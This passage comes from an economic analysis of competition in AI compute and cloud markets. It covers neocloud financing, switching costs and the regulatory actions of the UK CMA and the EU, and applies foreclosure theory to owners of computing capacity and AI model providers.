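Nebius depends on similar customers. In 2025 it announced contracts worth $17.4 billion with Microsoft and about $3 billion with Meta. It has since added Databricks, Datadog and Snowflake, which are much smaller buyers.

### Who pays for the chips

How much lenders will advance against a neocloud's chips and contracts decides how large an entrant can be. If an entrant has E dollars of its own and lenders cover a share a of the cost, it can buy a fleet worth:

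fleet = E ÷ (1 − a)

A new supplier with $1 billion of its own money can buy $5 billion of chips if lenders cover 80 percent of the price, but only $2.5 billion if they cover 60 percent. A moderate cut in the share that lenders cover can therefore halve the size of a new competitor.

Lenders became more cautious in late 2026, most clearly in Asia. In October, banks there were moving into chip lending, which private credit funds had dominated, according to Chuang and Liu's *Banks chase risky chip loans*. Banks had played key roles in loans of about $3.8 billion to three providers, though bankers still worried about how to value the chips over the longer term. In November, the United States began to require licences for exporting advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

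Lenders to Zankore, an Indonesian neocloud, then started asking whether it could legally receive its chips. Zankore has not drawn any of its $3.1 billion loan, according to The Business Times' *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny*. GMI Cloud had been seeking $300 million for a Thai data centre, and at least one fund declined to take part, according to NDTV's *Billions In Data Centre Deals Grind To Halt After Chip Curbs*. These lenders were reacting to a legal risk, so their caution is weak evidence that lenders everywhere will lend less against chips.

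The American evidence is mixed. CoreWeave closed a $2.6 billion loan in the third quarter, its first backed by shorter customer contracts, which suggests that some lenders were becoming more flexible. But its finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, ruled out further unsecured borrowing by the parent company through 2027 at current yields. The firm can still borrow against contracts, but investors demand very high interest rates to lend without that security.

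Customers have begun to fill the gap. CoreWeave expected about $9 billion of prepayments and deposits within three months, and Intrator said that prepayments and hardware partners such as Nvidia should fund most of its spending in 2027. Nvidia owns nearly 13 percent of CoreWeave. At Nebius, more than 90 percent of the contract value signed in the third quarter came with upfront payments. Those payments covered more than the full capital cost of the contracts, up from 50 to 60 percent a quarter earlier.

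When a large buyer pays for a new supplier so that it depends less on the old ones, economists call it sponsored entry. Sponsored entry gets data centres built that banks would not finance. It also lets the largest buyers decide who enters and who gets the capacity, because a startup that rents by the hour can't pay for a building two years ahead.

*CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) contrasts neoclouds with Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, which it describes as paying for data centres out of operating cash. The contrast is real but weakening, because the largest cloud companies are borrowing too. According to Reuters, the Bank of England warned in late November 2026 that AI borrowing was adding to risks in the financial system, and noted that these companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that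 year. If credit tightened for everyone, the hyperscalers could still build using profits from their other businesses, while a neocloud without customer prepayments might have to stop.

### Sites with power

Even a well-funded entrant needs electricity to run its chips. Akimitsu cites research that a typical new power plant in the United States now waits about five years for a grid connection, up from under two years in 2008, and that new transmission lines can take four to eight years. These delays slow the growth of the electricity supply that data centres draw on, though they don't measure how long a data centre itself waits for a connection.

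CoreWeave had more than 1.7 gigawatts in operation at the end of September 2026 and more than 4.6 gigawatts under contract. It would need more than three years to switch on the rest at the third quarter's pace of about 200 megawatts a quarter. Intrator says that almost all of its power is already online or has its permits, so it may well go faster. CoreWeave will add about one gigawatt in 2026 and expects to spend $37 billion to $39 billion that year, though some of that money pays for sites that open later. A firm that starts looking for power in 2027 would compete for sites with companies that signed their contracts years ago.

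### Whether entry has lowered concentration

Under the US merger guidelines, entry counts as an answer to market power only if it would be timely, likely, and sufficient to replace the competition that customers would lose. Entry has been fast since 2023, but its profitability is doubtful, because the two neoclouds with public accounts were still losing money when rents were at their highest in three years and needed their customers' cash to grow.

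New entrants are not yet large enough to have reduced concentration. The five largest owners gained share through 2025, and the revenue index fell in late 2026 mostly because Google was catching up with Amazon. The best evidence to the contrary is the jump in Nvidia's sales to smaller buyers, which should show up in ownership estimates for 2026.

Ownership may even overstate the effect of those purchases. Microsoft resells neocloud capacity, and Epoch AI notes that Meta rents from CoreWeave and Google. When a neocloud leases a building full of chips to a hyperscaler for five years, only that hyperscaler gains a new supplier until the lease ends. For now, this describes a large part of the capacity neoclouds have added. OpenAI has gained the most from that capacity. It once relied on Microsoft alone and now also uses Oracle and CoreWeave, so it can play its suppliers off against each other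 in a way that a small customer can't.

John Dinsdale, chief analyst at Synergy, expects many newcomers to struggle to make a profit and predicts consolidation. If Microsoft, with 19 percent of cloud revenue, bought CoreWeave, with 2 percent, the index would rise by 2 × 19 × 2 = 76 points. That is less than the 100-point rise at which the guidelines presume harm, and the market is also below their 1,800-point threshold. Officials could still object by defining a narrower market, such as large AI clusters. Microsoft might then argue that CoreWeave would fail without the deal. American agencies call the standard for that defence "demanding", and in 2025 and 2026 they pushed a struggling Ohio hospital to look for a buyer other than its local competitor, and it found one.

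## Whether customers can change supplier

New suppliers hold prices down only if customers can move to them. The best evidence on this comes from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which investigated ordinary cloud services from 2023 to 2025. The CMA's *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025) found that less than 1 percent of customers change provider in a year. Most customers in this market run websites, databases and company software, and very few rent accelerators.

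### What it costs to leave

Cloud providers usually let customers bring data in for free but charge an egress fee to take it out. Amazon's list prices start at 9 cents a gigabyte and fall to 5 cents for the largest volumes. Taking out 500 terabytes costs about $28,800, roughly what Amazon charges to store the same data for two and a half months. A firm that uses two clouds pays the fee every time data passes from one to the other. The CMA found that egress fees most affect smaller customers and those that store a lot of data relative to their spending.

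The work of moving programs usually costs more. Each large cloud sells its own databases, security tools and messaging systems on top of plain servers. A program written for Amazon's DynamoDB database won't run on Microsoft's Cosmos DB until engineers rewrite the parts that read and save data. Each cloud also has its own system of rules for which employees and programs may open which files, and a large company may have thousands of these rules to translate and test. Its staff also have to learn the new provider's tools.

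Suppose a firm spends $1 million a year on cloud services and finds a provider that is 10 percent cheaper. It has 500 terabytes of data to move. Four engineers, each costing $200,000 a year, spend six months on the switch, and the firm runs both clouds for three months to avoid an interruption. The last column assumes that AI coding agents do three quarters of the engineers' work at negligible cost.

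| Cost of moving | With egress fees | Without egress fees | Without fees, and with AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving data | $28,800 | $0 | $0 |
| Engineers | $400,000 | $400,000 | $100,000 |
| Paying for a second cloud | $225,000 | $225,000 | $225,000 |
| Total | $653,800 | $625,000 | $325,000 |
| Time to recover it | 6.5 years | 6.3 years | 3.3 years |

Abolishing egress fees barely changes this firm's decision, though it would matter more to a company with huge archives and a small computing bill. Coding agents could make a bigger difference. The CMA expects them to reduce the effort of switching "at least to a degree" (*Actions on cloud and business software through the UK digital markets competition*, 2026).

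Discounts can also discourage customers from moving part of their work. In a committed-spend agreement, a customer promises to spend a certain amount in return for lower prices. Suppose a customer uses $10 million of services at list prices and gets 10 percent off everything as long as it keeps using that much. If it moves $2 million of work to a rival, it loses the discount and pays $8 million for the rest, only $1 million less than before. The rival must therefore charge less than $1 million for that work to save the customer money. In general, a rival competing for a share s of the customer's spending must beat the list price by more than d ÷ s, where d is the discount. A rival competing for half the spending would have to beat it by only a little over 20 percent.

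The CMA accepted that these agreements influence where customers place work, but found that rivals can compete against them profitably and that they do not harm competition in their current form. Growth in demand probably helps, because a customer whose needs rise by 30 percent can keep its old commitment and place the extra work elsewhere. The CMA also cleared cloud credits, the free allowances that many startups receive, but warned that they could become harmful if they grew.

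The CMA objected much more strongly to Microsoft's software licences. Many companies depend on Windows Server or the SQL Server database, and Amazon and Google must buy licences from Microsoft to offer them. For some products, the wholesale price can be higher than the price Microsoft charges some of its own cloud customers. If Microsoft charged Amazon $80 for software that it sold to its own customers for $60, Amazon would have to give up $20 of its margin on the server to match Microsoft's total price. Microsoft doesn't supply some products to these rivals at all, and customers who already own licences for those products mostly can't use them on the rivals' clouds. The CMA found that customers use some of this software so much more on Microsoft's cloud than on its rivals' clouds that licensing must be part of the reason.

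### Concentration, profits and the firms' objections

The CMA defined two markets, infrastructure services and platform services, both covering the UK and the European Economic Area. Infrastructure services are processing, storage and networking, while platform services are the tools customers use to build and run applications. The CMA published market shares as ranges, shown here for 2024.

| Provider | Infrastructure services | Platform services |
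|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 30–40% | 20–30% |
| Amazon (AWS) | 30–40% | 10–20% |
| Google | 5–10% | 5–10% |

Even at the low end of these ranges, the infrastructure market has a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of at least 1,825, just above the US threshold for high concentration. The index for worldwide cloud revenue in late 2026 is much lower, at roughly 1,354.

The low switching rate may mean that customers are content or that they are stuck. Many told the CMA that the costs of moving or of using several clouds outweigh the benefits, which is consistent with both explanations. Small and medium-sized customers rarely use more than one cloud. Large customers do so more often but still spend most of their money with one main provider.

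Profits help to separate the two explanations, because a provider with contented customers and strong rivals would struggle to earn far more than investors require. The CMA compared AWS's and Microsoft's cloud profits with the capital employed in those businesses, and found that both firms had earned returns substantially above their cost of capital for several years. The CMA's *Appendix E Profitability analysis* leaves out Google because its cloud business first reported a profit in 2023. Google took many years to make its cloud profitable despite having money, engineers and data centres, which fits the CMA's view that entry is hard.

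AWS replied that the CMA's findings ignored "clear evidence of robust competition" in the IT services industry, according to TVBEurope's *UK Competition and Markets Authority calls for increased competition in cloud market*. That industry is much wider than the market the CMA examined, and presumably includes companies that run their own servers. Customers told the CMA that using the cloud had advantages over running their own servers.

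Microsoft said the market had "never been so dynamic and competitive", citing record investment and AI-driven change, according to National Technology News' *CMA finds Amazon and Microsoft harming competition in UK cloud market*. Microsoft (2025) had already told the CMA that the regulator's provisional decision relied on the wrong evidence. The CMA agreed that investment can benefit customers, but thought spending on this scale might also deter rivals. It also looked at providers' capacity, new customers and new revenue, and concluded that the two leaders' positions were likely to last. Data on new customers and revenue matter because the switching rate misses customers who keep their old work where it is and place new work elsewhere.

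ICLE, an American research centre that is often sceptical of competition regulation, objected that concentration is a poor guide to harm and that high profits can occur in competitive markets. Both points are true in general, since an efficient firm can earn more than its rivals. But efficiency is a weaker explanation for high returns that last for years in a market where few customers change supplier.

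Falling prices would be consistent with the CMA's case. The CMA's *Appendix F Pricing* explains that unit costs normally fall as providers grow, and that margins rise if costs fall faster than prices. The CMA gave its price study little weight because the study did not measure costs.

The investigation's figure of £500 million a year illustrates what British customers would lose if prices were 5 percent too high, based on spending of £10.5 billion in 2024. The investigation did not measure how much customers overpay.

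### What the CMA did next

The panel that ran the investigation recommended that the CMA's board prioritise investigating whether AWS and Microsoft have "strategic market status" in cloud services, which would let the CMA write binding rules for each firm. On 31 March 2026 the board announced that it would not open those investigations for now. It accepted voluntary changes from both companies instead. The board's chair, Doug Gurr, who used to run Amazon's British business, had recused himself.

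Customers who leave AWS or Microsoft's cloud, or stop using just one of its services, now have 180 days to move their data out for free. The limit had been 90 days at AWS and 60 at Microsoft. According to the CMA's *Appendix N Egress fees free switching programmes*, Google had defended a 60-day limit in its own programme as long enough. AWS and Microsoft also agreed to charge customers who use several clouds no more than the cost of moving data between them, and to connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's.

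How much egress costs a provider is open to dispute. In a provisional version of the CMA's *Appendix Q*, AWS said that some of the costs it assigns to egress also relate to transfers within its own network. A provider that assigns more of those shared costs to egress can charge more for it and still comply with a rule limiting charges to cost.

Steptoe's *UK Competition and Markets Authority accepts voluntary commitments to address cloud market*, a law firm's commentary, calls the settlement exceptional because the CMA accepted it before even opening a strategic market status investigation. In The Stack's *AWS, Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword*, Kip Meek, who chaired the earlier inquiry, called the board's approach "perfectly sensible and pragmatic". Simon Hansford of Civo, a smaller British cloud provider that charges no egress fees, warned that voluntary commitments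 are difficult to enforce. AWS and Microsoft partly answered this concern by promising to write the egress terms into customers' contracts. Customers could then sue over those terms, though not over the better connections between clouds.

The CMA's board saw no material progress on Microsoft's licences and opened a separate investigation into its business software in May. On 16 October the CMA proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status for business software. If it confirms this, it plans to examine whether customers can freely choose which cloud they use their licences on. It aims to decide by February 2027, according to Verdict's *CMA launches probe into Microsoft business software ecosystem*.

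The regulator's October review of the cloud commitments found that both companies had taken material steps but could do more. The CMA's *Business software and cloud services* (2026) records that on 19 November it asked developers about their use of access-permission systems and Kubernetes, free software that runs containers across many machines. Containers managed by Kubernetes are fairly easy to move, but the permissions around them often aren't. The CMA is therefore looking at the engineering work, which is the largest cost in the example above.

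### The EU's rules

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives cloud customers a legal right to switch providers. A provider can require at most two months' notice and must normally complete the move within 30 days, or within seven months if it shows that 30 days is technically unfeasible. Until 12 January 2027 it may charge a departing customer no more than the switch costs the provider, and from that date it may not charge for switching at all. Customers who use several clouds at once may still have to pay for data transfers between them, but only at cost.

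The act also requires providers of basic infrastructure to take reasonable steps to help customers get equivalent results on the new cloud, and providers of other services to offer open interfaces. But a customer that rewrites its software still pays its own engineers. The act does not count penalties for ending a contract early as switching charges, so a customer two years into a five-year commitment can take its data away for free and still owe money for the remaining three years.

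The Digital Markets Act puts extra duties on very large platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. In November 2025 the European Commission opened two investigations into whether AWS and Microsoft's Azure should be designated as gatekeepers, and a third into whether the act's existing duties suit cloud services (*Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services under the Digital Markets* (2025)). Many of those duties were designed for consumer platforms such as app stores.

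On 25 June 2026 the European Commission announced its preliminary view that Amazon and Microsoft should be designated as gatekeepers for their cloud services under the Digital Markets Act, even though neither meets the act's numerical thresholds (*Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026). The Commission cited high switching costs, lock-in and the two firms' long-standing lead. AWS has 30 percent of the European cloud market and Azure has 25 percent, according to TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way*.

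Maruccia reports in *European Commission moves to designate Amazon and Microsoft as cloud gatekeepers* that Amazon responded that the extra rules could damage Europe's competitiveness, while Microsoft said the Commission had overlooked the growth of Google's cloud and its Gemini models. Microsoft has a point, since Google has been catching up with Amazon in worldwide cloud revenue, but Google's gains don't show that existing customers can easily leave Amazon.

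The Commission had not made a final decision by the end of November. According to CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper*, two people with direct knowledge of the matter expected one within weeks. They said the two cloud services would face new conditions as well as the existing duties. Amazon and Microsoft would then have six months to comply.

### Large tenants of AI chips

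The CMA found that rented accelerators and ordinary cloud services are not substitutes, and that only a few customers, mainly AI developers, use accelerators. The switching rate it reported is therefore almost no evidence of how AI labs behave.

Egress fees barely affect these customers. Renting 1,000 H100s for a month at October's price of $2.74 an hour each costs $2 million, and moving 500 terabytes of training data out would add about 1.4 percent. A finished model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills 2 terabytes and costs about $180 to move. Labs also rely less on the provider's databases and office software, and can often run the same containers on any cloud with the same chips. Moving to a different kind of chip is harder, largely because of Nvidia's CUDA software.

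Announced deals show that the largest tenants use several suppliers. OpenAI rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents from Google, Amazon and SpaceX. These companies have enormous budgets, so their deals provide little information about whether a startup with 500 chips could do the same.

Long contracts keep these tenants from switching suppliers more than technology does. A lab that finds a cheaper supplier in the second year of a five-year contract must keep paying or sublet its chips. Growth gives the lab bargaining power because suppliers can compete for its new capacity. If its needs double in a year, at least half of the next year's capacity is new. If its needs stop growing and its five-year contracts end at an even pace, only about a fifth of its capacity comes up for renewal each year. Slower growth could therefore tie labs much more closely to their suppliers,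 even if no supplier changed its terms.

### Firms that buy AI with the rest of their cloud

A smaller firm may keep its AI work in the general cloud that already holds its data. At October 2026 prices, running eight H100s all year would cost about $226,000 more on Amazon's cloud than on a neocloud. Some firms may pay the extra for better service, and others because it may be cheaper than moving their data and security rules or running them across two clouds.

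Many firms pay their cloud provider for access to AI models rather than renting chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google each offer models from several developers, so a customer can often change models without changing cloud provider. Changing provider becomes harder once the firm builds an AI agent that reads its sales records and sends email, because the agent depends on permissions and databases in that provider's cloud. Amazon and Microsoft have adopted shared standards for connecting agents to other software, including the Model Context Protocol. The CMA thinks the standards may eventually make switching easier, but they don't move a firm's data or rewrite its permissions.

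The two regulators differ on how much AI already affects the choice of cloud. In July 2025 the CMA found that AI played a limited role but expected it to become more important. Eleven months later the Commission called AI tools and partnerships "a decisive factor" in cloud purchasing, and said that AWS and Azure seemed to keep much of the demand that AI created. The Commission's finding is preliminary but more recent, and firms adopted AI quickly in the months between.

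If the Commission is right, AI could tie smaller firms more closely to their current cloud provider, although a firm choosing its first AI tools might also pick a new provider for them. AWS and Microsoft have agreed to give the CMA information on how many customers use the new switching and multi-cloud schemes. Separate figures for customers that buy AI services would show whether they can leave more easily than other customers.

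## When an owner of computing capacity gains by entering its customers' markets

A software firm that can't easily leave its cloud provider is more exposed if that provider also sells a competing product. The largest owners of computing capacity sell their own AI services, but they don't necessarily gain by weakening the firms that rent from them, because they also earn money by renting to rivals. Economists use the theory of foreclosure to work out when an owner earns more by shutting a rival out than by renting to it.

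### Why a monopolist may have nothing to gain

Suppose a single firm owns all the compute that software firms need to offer some AI service. At a price of P dollars per unit, users buy Q = 20 − P million units a year. Each unit requires compute that costs the owner $2 to supply and other inputs, such as staff and marketing, that cost $3.

If many software firms compete, they sell at cost. When the owner charges them w dollars per unit for compute, the service sells for w + 3 dollars and users buy 17 − w million units. The owner earns, in millions of dollars:

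(w − 2) × (17 − w)

The owner's best rental price is $9.50, halfway between $2 and $17. The service then sells for $12.50, users buy 7.5 million units, and the owner earns $56.25 million. The software firms only cover their costs.

Suppose the owner shuts out the software firms and sells the service itself. Each unit costs it $5, so it earns (P − 5) × (20 − P) million dollars. The best price and the profit are again $12.50 and $56.25 million. Users will pay only so much for the finished service, and the owner can already collect all the available profit through the price of compute. Rey and Tirole (2006), in *A Primer on Foreclosure*, trace this single monopoly profit argument to the Chicago School of economists and lawyers, including Robert Bork and Richard Posner.

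The owner may even lose by entering if its customers do their job better than it could. If the software firms could supply the other inputs for $2 instead of $3, for example, the owner would charge $10 for compute and earn $64 million.

The argument assumes that each unit of the service needs a fixed amount of compute, which is doubtful for AI. When compute is expensive, a software firm can switch to a smaller model or pay engineers to make the same model run faster. Riordan (2005), in *Competitive Effects of Vertical Integration*, explains that a monopolist's high price leads customers to make too many of these substitutions. An owner that runs the service itself uses the cheapest mix of inputs, so it gains by entering. The price users pay could rise or fall.

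### When a merger lowers the price

The result also changes if a single software firm controls access to the users, perhaps because they all keep their work in its product. The owner still does best by charging $9.50 for compute. The software firm pays $12.50 per unit in total and adds its own margin, so the service sells for $16.25 and users buy only 3.75 million units. The owner earns $28.1 million and the software firm $14.1 million, about $42.2 million together.

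If the two merge, the price falls to $12.50, sales double and profit rises to $56.25 million. Users and shareholders both gain because the merged firm avoids the double markup that gives Nvidia a reason to want many competing clouds.

A contract can sometimes achieve the same result. The owner could sell compute at its own cost of $2 a unit and charge a fixed yearly fee. The software firm would then choose the $12.50 price on its own, and the fee would determine how the two firms split the $56.25 million. Riordan notes that such deals tend to fail when the owner doesn't know how much the customer's business is worth. That is a realistic problem for year-old AI products.

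The evidence Riordan reviews is mixed. American cable companies that owned film channels sold more subscriptions, as the theory predicts, but a study of yoghurt found no sign of double markups between manufacturers and shops.

A merged AI firm may also give up its choice of suppliers. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) analyses a merger between a company that develops a model and one that adapts models for customers. The merged firm no longer charges itself a licence fee, so it puts more effort into adapting the model. But if it must always use its own model, it can't switch to a newcomer's model that is cheaper to adapt. Similarly, a cloud company that insisted on using its own chips couldn't switch to a newcomer's.

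### When the owner can't charge its best price

Suppose that a regulator caps the price of compute at $5 and that many software firms compete again. The service sells for $8, users buy 12 million units and the owner earns $3 on each, or $36 million. If the owner stops renting and sells the service itself, the cap no longer limits its earnings. It charges $12.50 and makes $56.25 million. The owner gains $20.25 million by shutting its customers out, and users pay $4.50 more per unit. The owner would have the same incentive when a long contract signed at low rents came up for renewal.

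Narechania and Sitaraman propose that cloud providers have a duty to serve every customer. That duty would stop the owner from refusing its rivals, but the owner could still give them worse service. If it slows their service until users value it at $2 less than the owner's, the owner can sell its own service for $10 and earn $50 million. If the gap is $4.50, it earns the full $56.25 million without refusing anyone. Rey and Tirole note that regulating the price of access can lead a network owner to delay connecting its rivals or to connect them badly.

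If competition is what holds the rent at $5, the firms that one owner turns away can rent from another and keep selling the service for $8. The owner can't charge more than $8 either, so it earns no more by entering than by renting. Shutting customers out is profitable only if they have nowhere else to rent, so the earlier evidence on entry and switching matters here too.

### Secret deals

Even a monopolist free to set its price may be unable to collect the full monopoly profit. Hart and Tirole (1990) showed that it can reduce its own profit by negotiating with each customer in private.

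Suppose the owner supplies two software firms, each of which pays a fixed sum for a fixed amount of compute. The owner would like to sell each firm enough compute for 3.75 million units of the service, so that the service sells for $12.50. But once the first firm has signed, the owner and the second firm can do better by secretly agreeing on enough compute for 5.625 million units. The price of the service then drops to about $10.63, and the first firm, which paid for its compute expecting a price of $12.50, loses $7 million. Firms that expect this refuse to pay as much. Each ends up buying enough compute for 5 million units, the service sells for $10, and the owner earns $50 million.

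The more customers the owner has, the worse this gets. With n software firms it earns 225n ÷ (n + 1)² million dollars.

| Software firms supplied | Price of the service | Owner's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12.50 | $56.25 million |
| 2 | $10.00 | $50.00 million |
| 4 | $8.00 | $36.00 million |
| 9 | $6.50 | $20.25 million |

An owner with its own software business can stop supplying rival software firms and recover the $56.25 million monopoly profit that secret deals had eroded. Customers and investors can believe that it won't offer a rival a cheap deal, because that would cut its own software sales. In this case, foreclosure makes users pay more.

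This theory fits compute in that most large deals are private. Rey and Tirole conclude that if regulators require the same terms for every customer, prices can rise to the monopoly level, because the owner can no longer make secret deals. In the example with two firms, the price of the service would rise from $10 to $12.50. Equal-terms rules are safer when customers can rent from several owners.

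The evidence for foreclosure is thin. In laboratory games that Riordan describes, integrated owners restricted output and earned more, as predicted, but the people playing the customers often rejected lopsided offers. In the United States, concrete prices fell where more firms made both concrete and the cement that goes into it. That fits savings from integration better than foreclosure.

### Entering to protect the compute business

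An owner may also enter to defend its original business. Suppose a large customer might build its own data centres, or pay a new supplier to build them, and the resulting competition would hold the price of compute at $5. The owner's yearly profit would then fall from $56.25 million to at most $36 million. If there is a one-in-four chance of this happening and lasting five years, the owner's expected loss is about $25 million, and it would give up that much in rent now to prevent it.

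American courts found this kind of motive in the Microsoft case. Netscape's web browser earned little compared with Windows, but programs written to run in a browser could have made the choice of operating system less important. In 2001 an appeals court upheld the finding that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly. The closest equivalent in computing capacity would be software that lets customers easily move AI work between clouds.

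Shutting out a large lab could easily backfire, though. The lab would have to find another supplier, and its money would help that supplier grow. The owner would need to be confident that the alternative would take years to build.

Customers may also leave before the owner has treated them unfairly. In 1995 AT&T decided to split off its telephone equipment business. The regional telephone companies bought much of that equipment and were about to compete with AT&T in telephone service, so they had reason to fear that AT&T would favour its own service. Rey and Tirole show that in such a case an owner can earn more by separating the two businesses than by keeping both.

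Entry can help the owner in negotiations even if it never shuts anyone out. Suppose a dispute with a lab would cost the owner $10 million a month in rent. If the owner has a similar product and would earn $6 million a month in profit from lab users who switch to it during the dispute, its net loss is only $4 million a month. The owner can hold out for longer and probably get a higher rent. *What should the encroaching supplier do?* (2026) models a supplier that sells to end users alongside its own customers. It lists several outcomes between peaceful coexistence and exclusion. The supplier might keep a competitor just at break-even, or even close its own production unit.

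### A model of worse service in AI

*The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) applies the theory to companies that sell developers access to AI models through an API, a connection that lets one program use another. These companies are one step closer to users than owners of bare chips, but have similar incentives.

The model has one provider, which sells access and runs its own application, and several rival applications that depend on the provider. Users choose among all the applications. Besanson makes three main assumptions. First, an application's quality is a weighted average of the service it gets from the provider and the effort its developers put in. Second, each improvement in service costs the provider more than the last. Third, the rivals are identical, and more of them stay in the market when the service is good.

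The provider first sets the access fee and the quality of service for itself and for its rivals. Rivals then decide whether to enter, how much effort to make and what to charge. The gap between the service the provider gives itself and the service it gives rivals comes out as:

gap = { α × m × S × [(1 − S) + s] − p × ρ × η ÷ q } ÷ γ

Here α is the share of an application's quality that depends on the provider's service, m is the provider's profit margin on its own application, S is that application's market share and s is each rival's share. The access fee is p, ρ is the chance that a rival is active, η measures how strongly that chance responds to service quality, and q is the quality rivals get. A higher γ means good service costs more to supply.

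The part before the minus sign is what the provider gains when users move to its own application, and the part after it is the access fees it loses when rivals give up. A provider has more reason to treat rivals badly when it earns high margins on its own products, and less when it earns a lot from access fees. The $5 price cap increased the incentive to treat rivals badly because it made them less valuable as customers.

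Besanson's extensions of the model don't require a gap from the start. A provider might treat developers well until they depend on it, then worsen the service, a pattern called "open early, closed late". If a developer could earn $10 million a year with another provider but would have to spend $5 million to move, its current provider can cut the developer's profit to about $5 million before the developer leaves. The companion policy paper, also called *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), argues that foreclosure in AI will often work through worse service and steering instead of posted prices. An example of steering is an AI assistant sending a user's request to the provider's own shopping tool when another would do better.

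A provider could also keep its best model for itself and a few partners. Besanson thinks this advantage would last longer than the one from giving rivals slower service, because rivals can't catch up by improving their own servers. But the restriction may be justified if the model is dangerous, and Besanson would accept it if the provider publishes its reasons, gives access to competitors with a similar need and sets out the conditions for wider release.

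The paper's numbers for real companies are much weaker than its logic. It reports a service gap of about 0.27 for Google and 0.20 for OpenAI, on a scale from 0 to 1, and claims that readers can reproduce these figures from its inputs, but they can't. In the model, the provider's service to itself equals α × m × S × (1 − S) ÷ γ. Google's inputs are 0.8 for α, 0.4 for m and 1 for γ, and S × (1 − S) is never more than 0.25, so Google's service to itself, and therefore the gap, can be at most 0.08. With the other published inputs, rivals would get a quality of about 0.19, more than Google's own maximum, so the formula predicts no mistreatment. The ranking of companies also depends heavily on a score for how many products each one owns, which doesn't appear in the formula.

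Besanson presents the figures as a comparison of risks, not as estimates, and lists other limits. The model has only one provider, although three large ones were competing for business customers in April 2026. Developers increasingly use software that switches between models, which makes them less dependent on any one provider. Nobody had systematically measured whether rivals get worse service, and there was no public evidence that Anthropic favoured its own coding tool over competing tools built on its models.

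### Learning from customers

An owner can also learn from its customers' usage which markets are worth entering. Suppose ten software firms each spend $10 million on a different product and one succeeds. An owner that can see whose usage is growing could copy the winner for $10 million, while finding it alone would have cost about $100 million. Something similar happens in online retail, where the economists Feng Zhu and Qihong Liu found in 2018 that Amazon was more likely to start selling a product itself if independent sellers on its site had done well with it.

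How much an owner can learn about its customers depends on what it sells. A company that rents out bare chips sees little more than how many a customer uses and how busy they are. A company that sells access to a model may see users' questions and the model's answers, if its contracts allow it. Marciniak points out that a firm operating at every stage, from cloud to office software, can use what it learns from users to improve its next products.

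Customers have protected themselves fairly well so far. Narayanan and Kapur report in *Up the Stack* that companies have been reluctant to let AI developers train on their data, but they warn that one willing customer in each industry might be enough. Customers can also gain an advantage over their suppliers, because the firm closest to the user sees the most of what users do. According to Marcus Abramovitch's essay *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)*, the coding tool Cursor used other companies' models while collecting data on which code changes its users preferred, then trained its own models on that data.

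### Keeping scarce chips or renting them out

All these cases assume that the owner can supply as much compute as it likes. In a shortage, each hour it rents out is an hour it can't use itself. An owner that only wants to maximise profit will then keep a chip-hour if its own use would earn more than the rent, after paying for everything else that use requires.

Suppose an owner's advertising system earns $12 per chip-hour on 40 percent of its chips, its chatbot earns $7 on another 30 percent, and its research projects are worth $3 on the rest. At a market rent of $5, it keeps 70 percent of its chips and rents out the other 30 percent. If rents rise to $9, it would earn more by closing the chatbot and renting out 60 percent. Rising rents can therefore bring more capacity onto the market before anyone builds a new data centre.

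Dylan Patel, who founded SemiAnalysis, describes the choice between renting out chips and using them in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028* (August 2026). Patel says that compute usually costs labs $10 million to $15 million a year per megawatt, and that SpaceX could charge $25 million to $40 million because its chips were already running. At about 480 of Nvidia's GB300 chips per megawatt, SpaceX's rents come to roughly $6 to $9.50 per chip-hour. SpaceX or Meta would need to earn more than that from its own products to justify using the chips itself.

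Patel also says that Anthropic's revenue has been as high as $50 million per megawatt, which would explain why it can outbid others. That figure may overstate what a lab can afford. If it covers only the chips that serve customers, and those are 40 percent of the total, as Patel suggests for the industry, revenue averages $20 million per megawatt across all the lab's chips. A lab that pays $25 million per megawatt is then betting on what its next model will earn. An extra megawatt may also bring in less than the average, since the lab's best customers are already paying.

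An owner that follows this rule will sometimes refuse to rent to a competitor, so whether a refusal is foreclosure depends on the owner's reason. Suppose its own use of a chip earns $5 an hour and a rival lab offers $6. Under the rule, the owner should rent. But if the rival's improved product would take $1.50 of profit from the owner's product for every hour rented, the owner does better by keeping the chip. It has then turned down the more valuable use in order to weaken a competitor. If the lab could rent the same kind of chip from someone else, the owner would lose the $1.50 anyway and would do better to take the $6.

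A large owner might also rent chips it doesn't need. Riordan explains that a firm can hurt its rivals by bidding up the price of a scarce input, as long as it supplies much of its own. If the hourly rent per chip rises by $1, a rival that rents all its chips pays $1 more per chip, while a firm that owns 80 percent of its chips pays an average of 20 cents more. The strategy is most likely to waste resources when the firm has a large share of the final market and a small share of the scarce input.

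### Selling finished work

The keep-or-rent rule leads to the claim that, if AI becomes able to do most office work, a company with the best AI could earn more by doing the work itself than by letting others use its models or chips. It would sell finished software, legal advice or medicines, and would compete with its former customers in every industry at once.

The idea is older than ChatGPT. AI Now Institute (2024) recounts how an audience laughed when Sam Altman said that OpenAI would build a generally intelligent system and then ask it how to make money. According to Fortune (2026), the investor Gavin Baker said in August 2026 that people he trusted had told him that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Patel notes that Amodei has denied saying this.

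The strongest version of the argument for entry starts from the Dwarkesh Podcast estimate that a chip able to do a software engineer's job would be worth more than $250,000 a year. A customer that rents the AI keeps part of that value, which the AI company could capture by doing the work itself.

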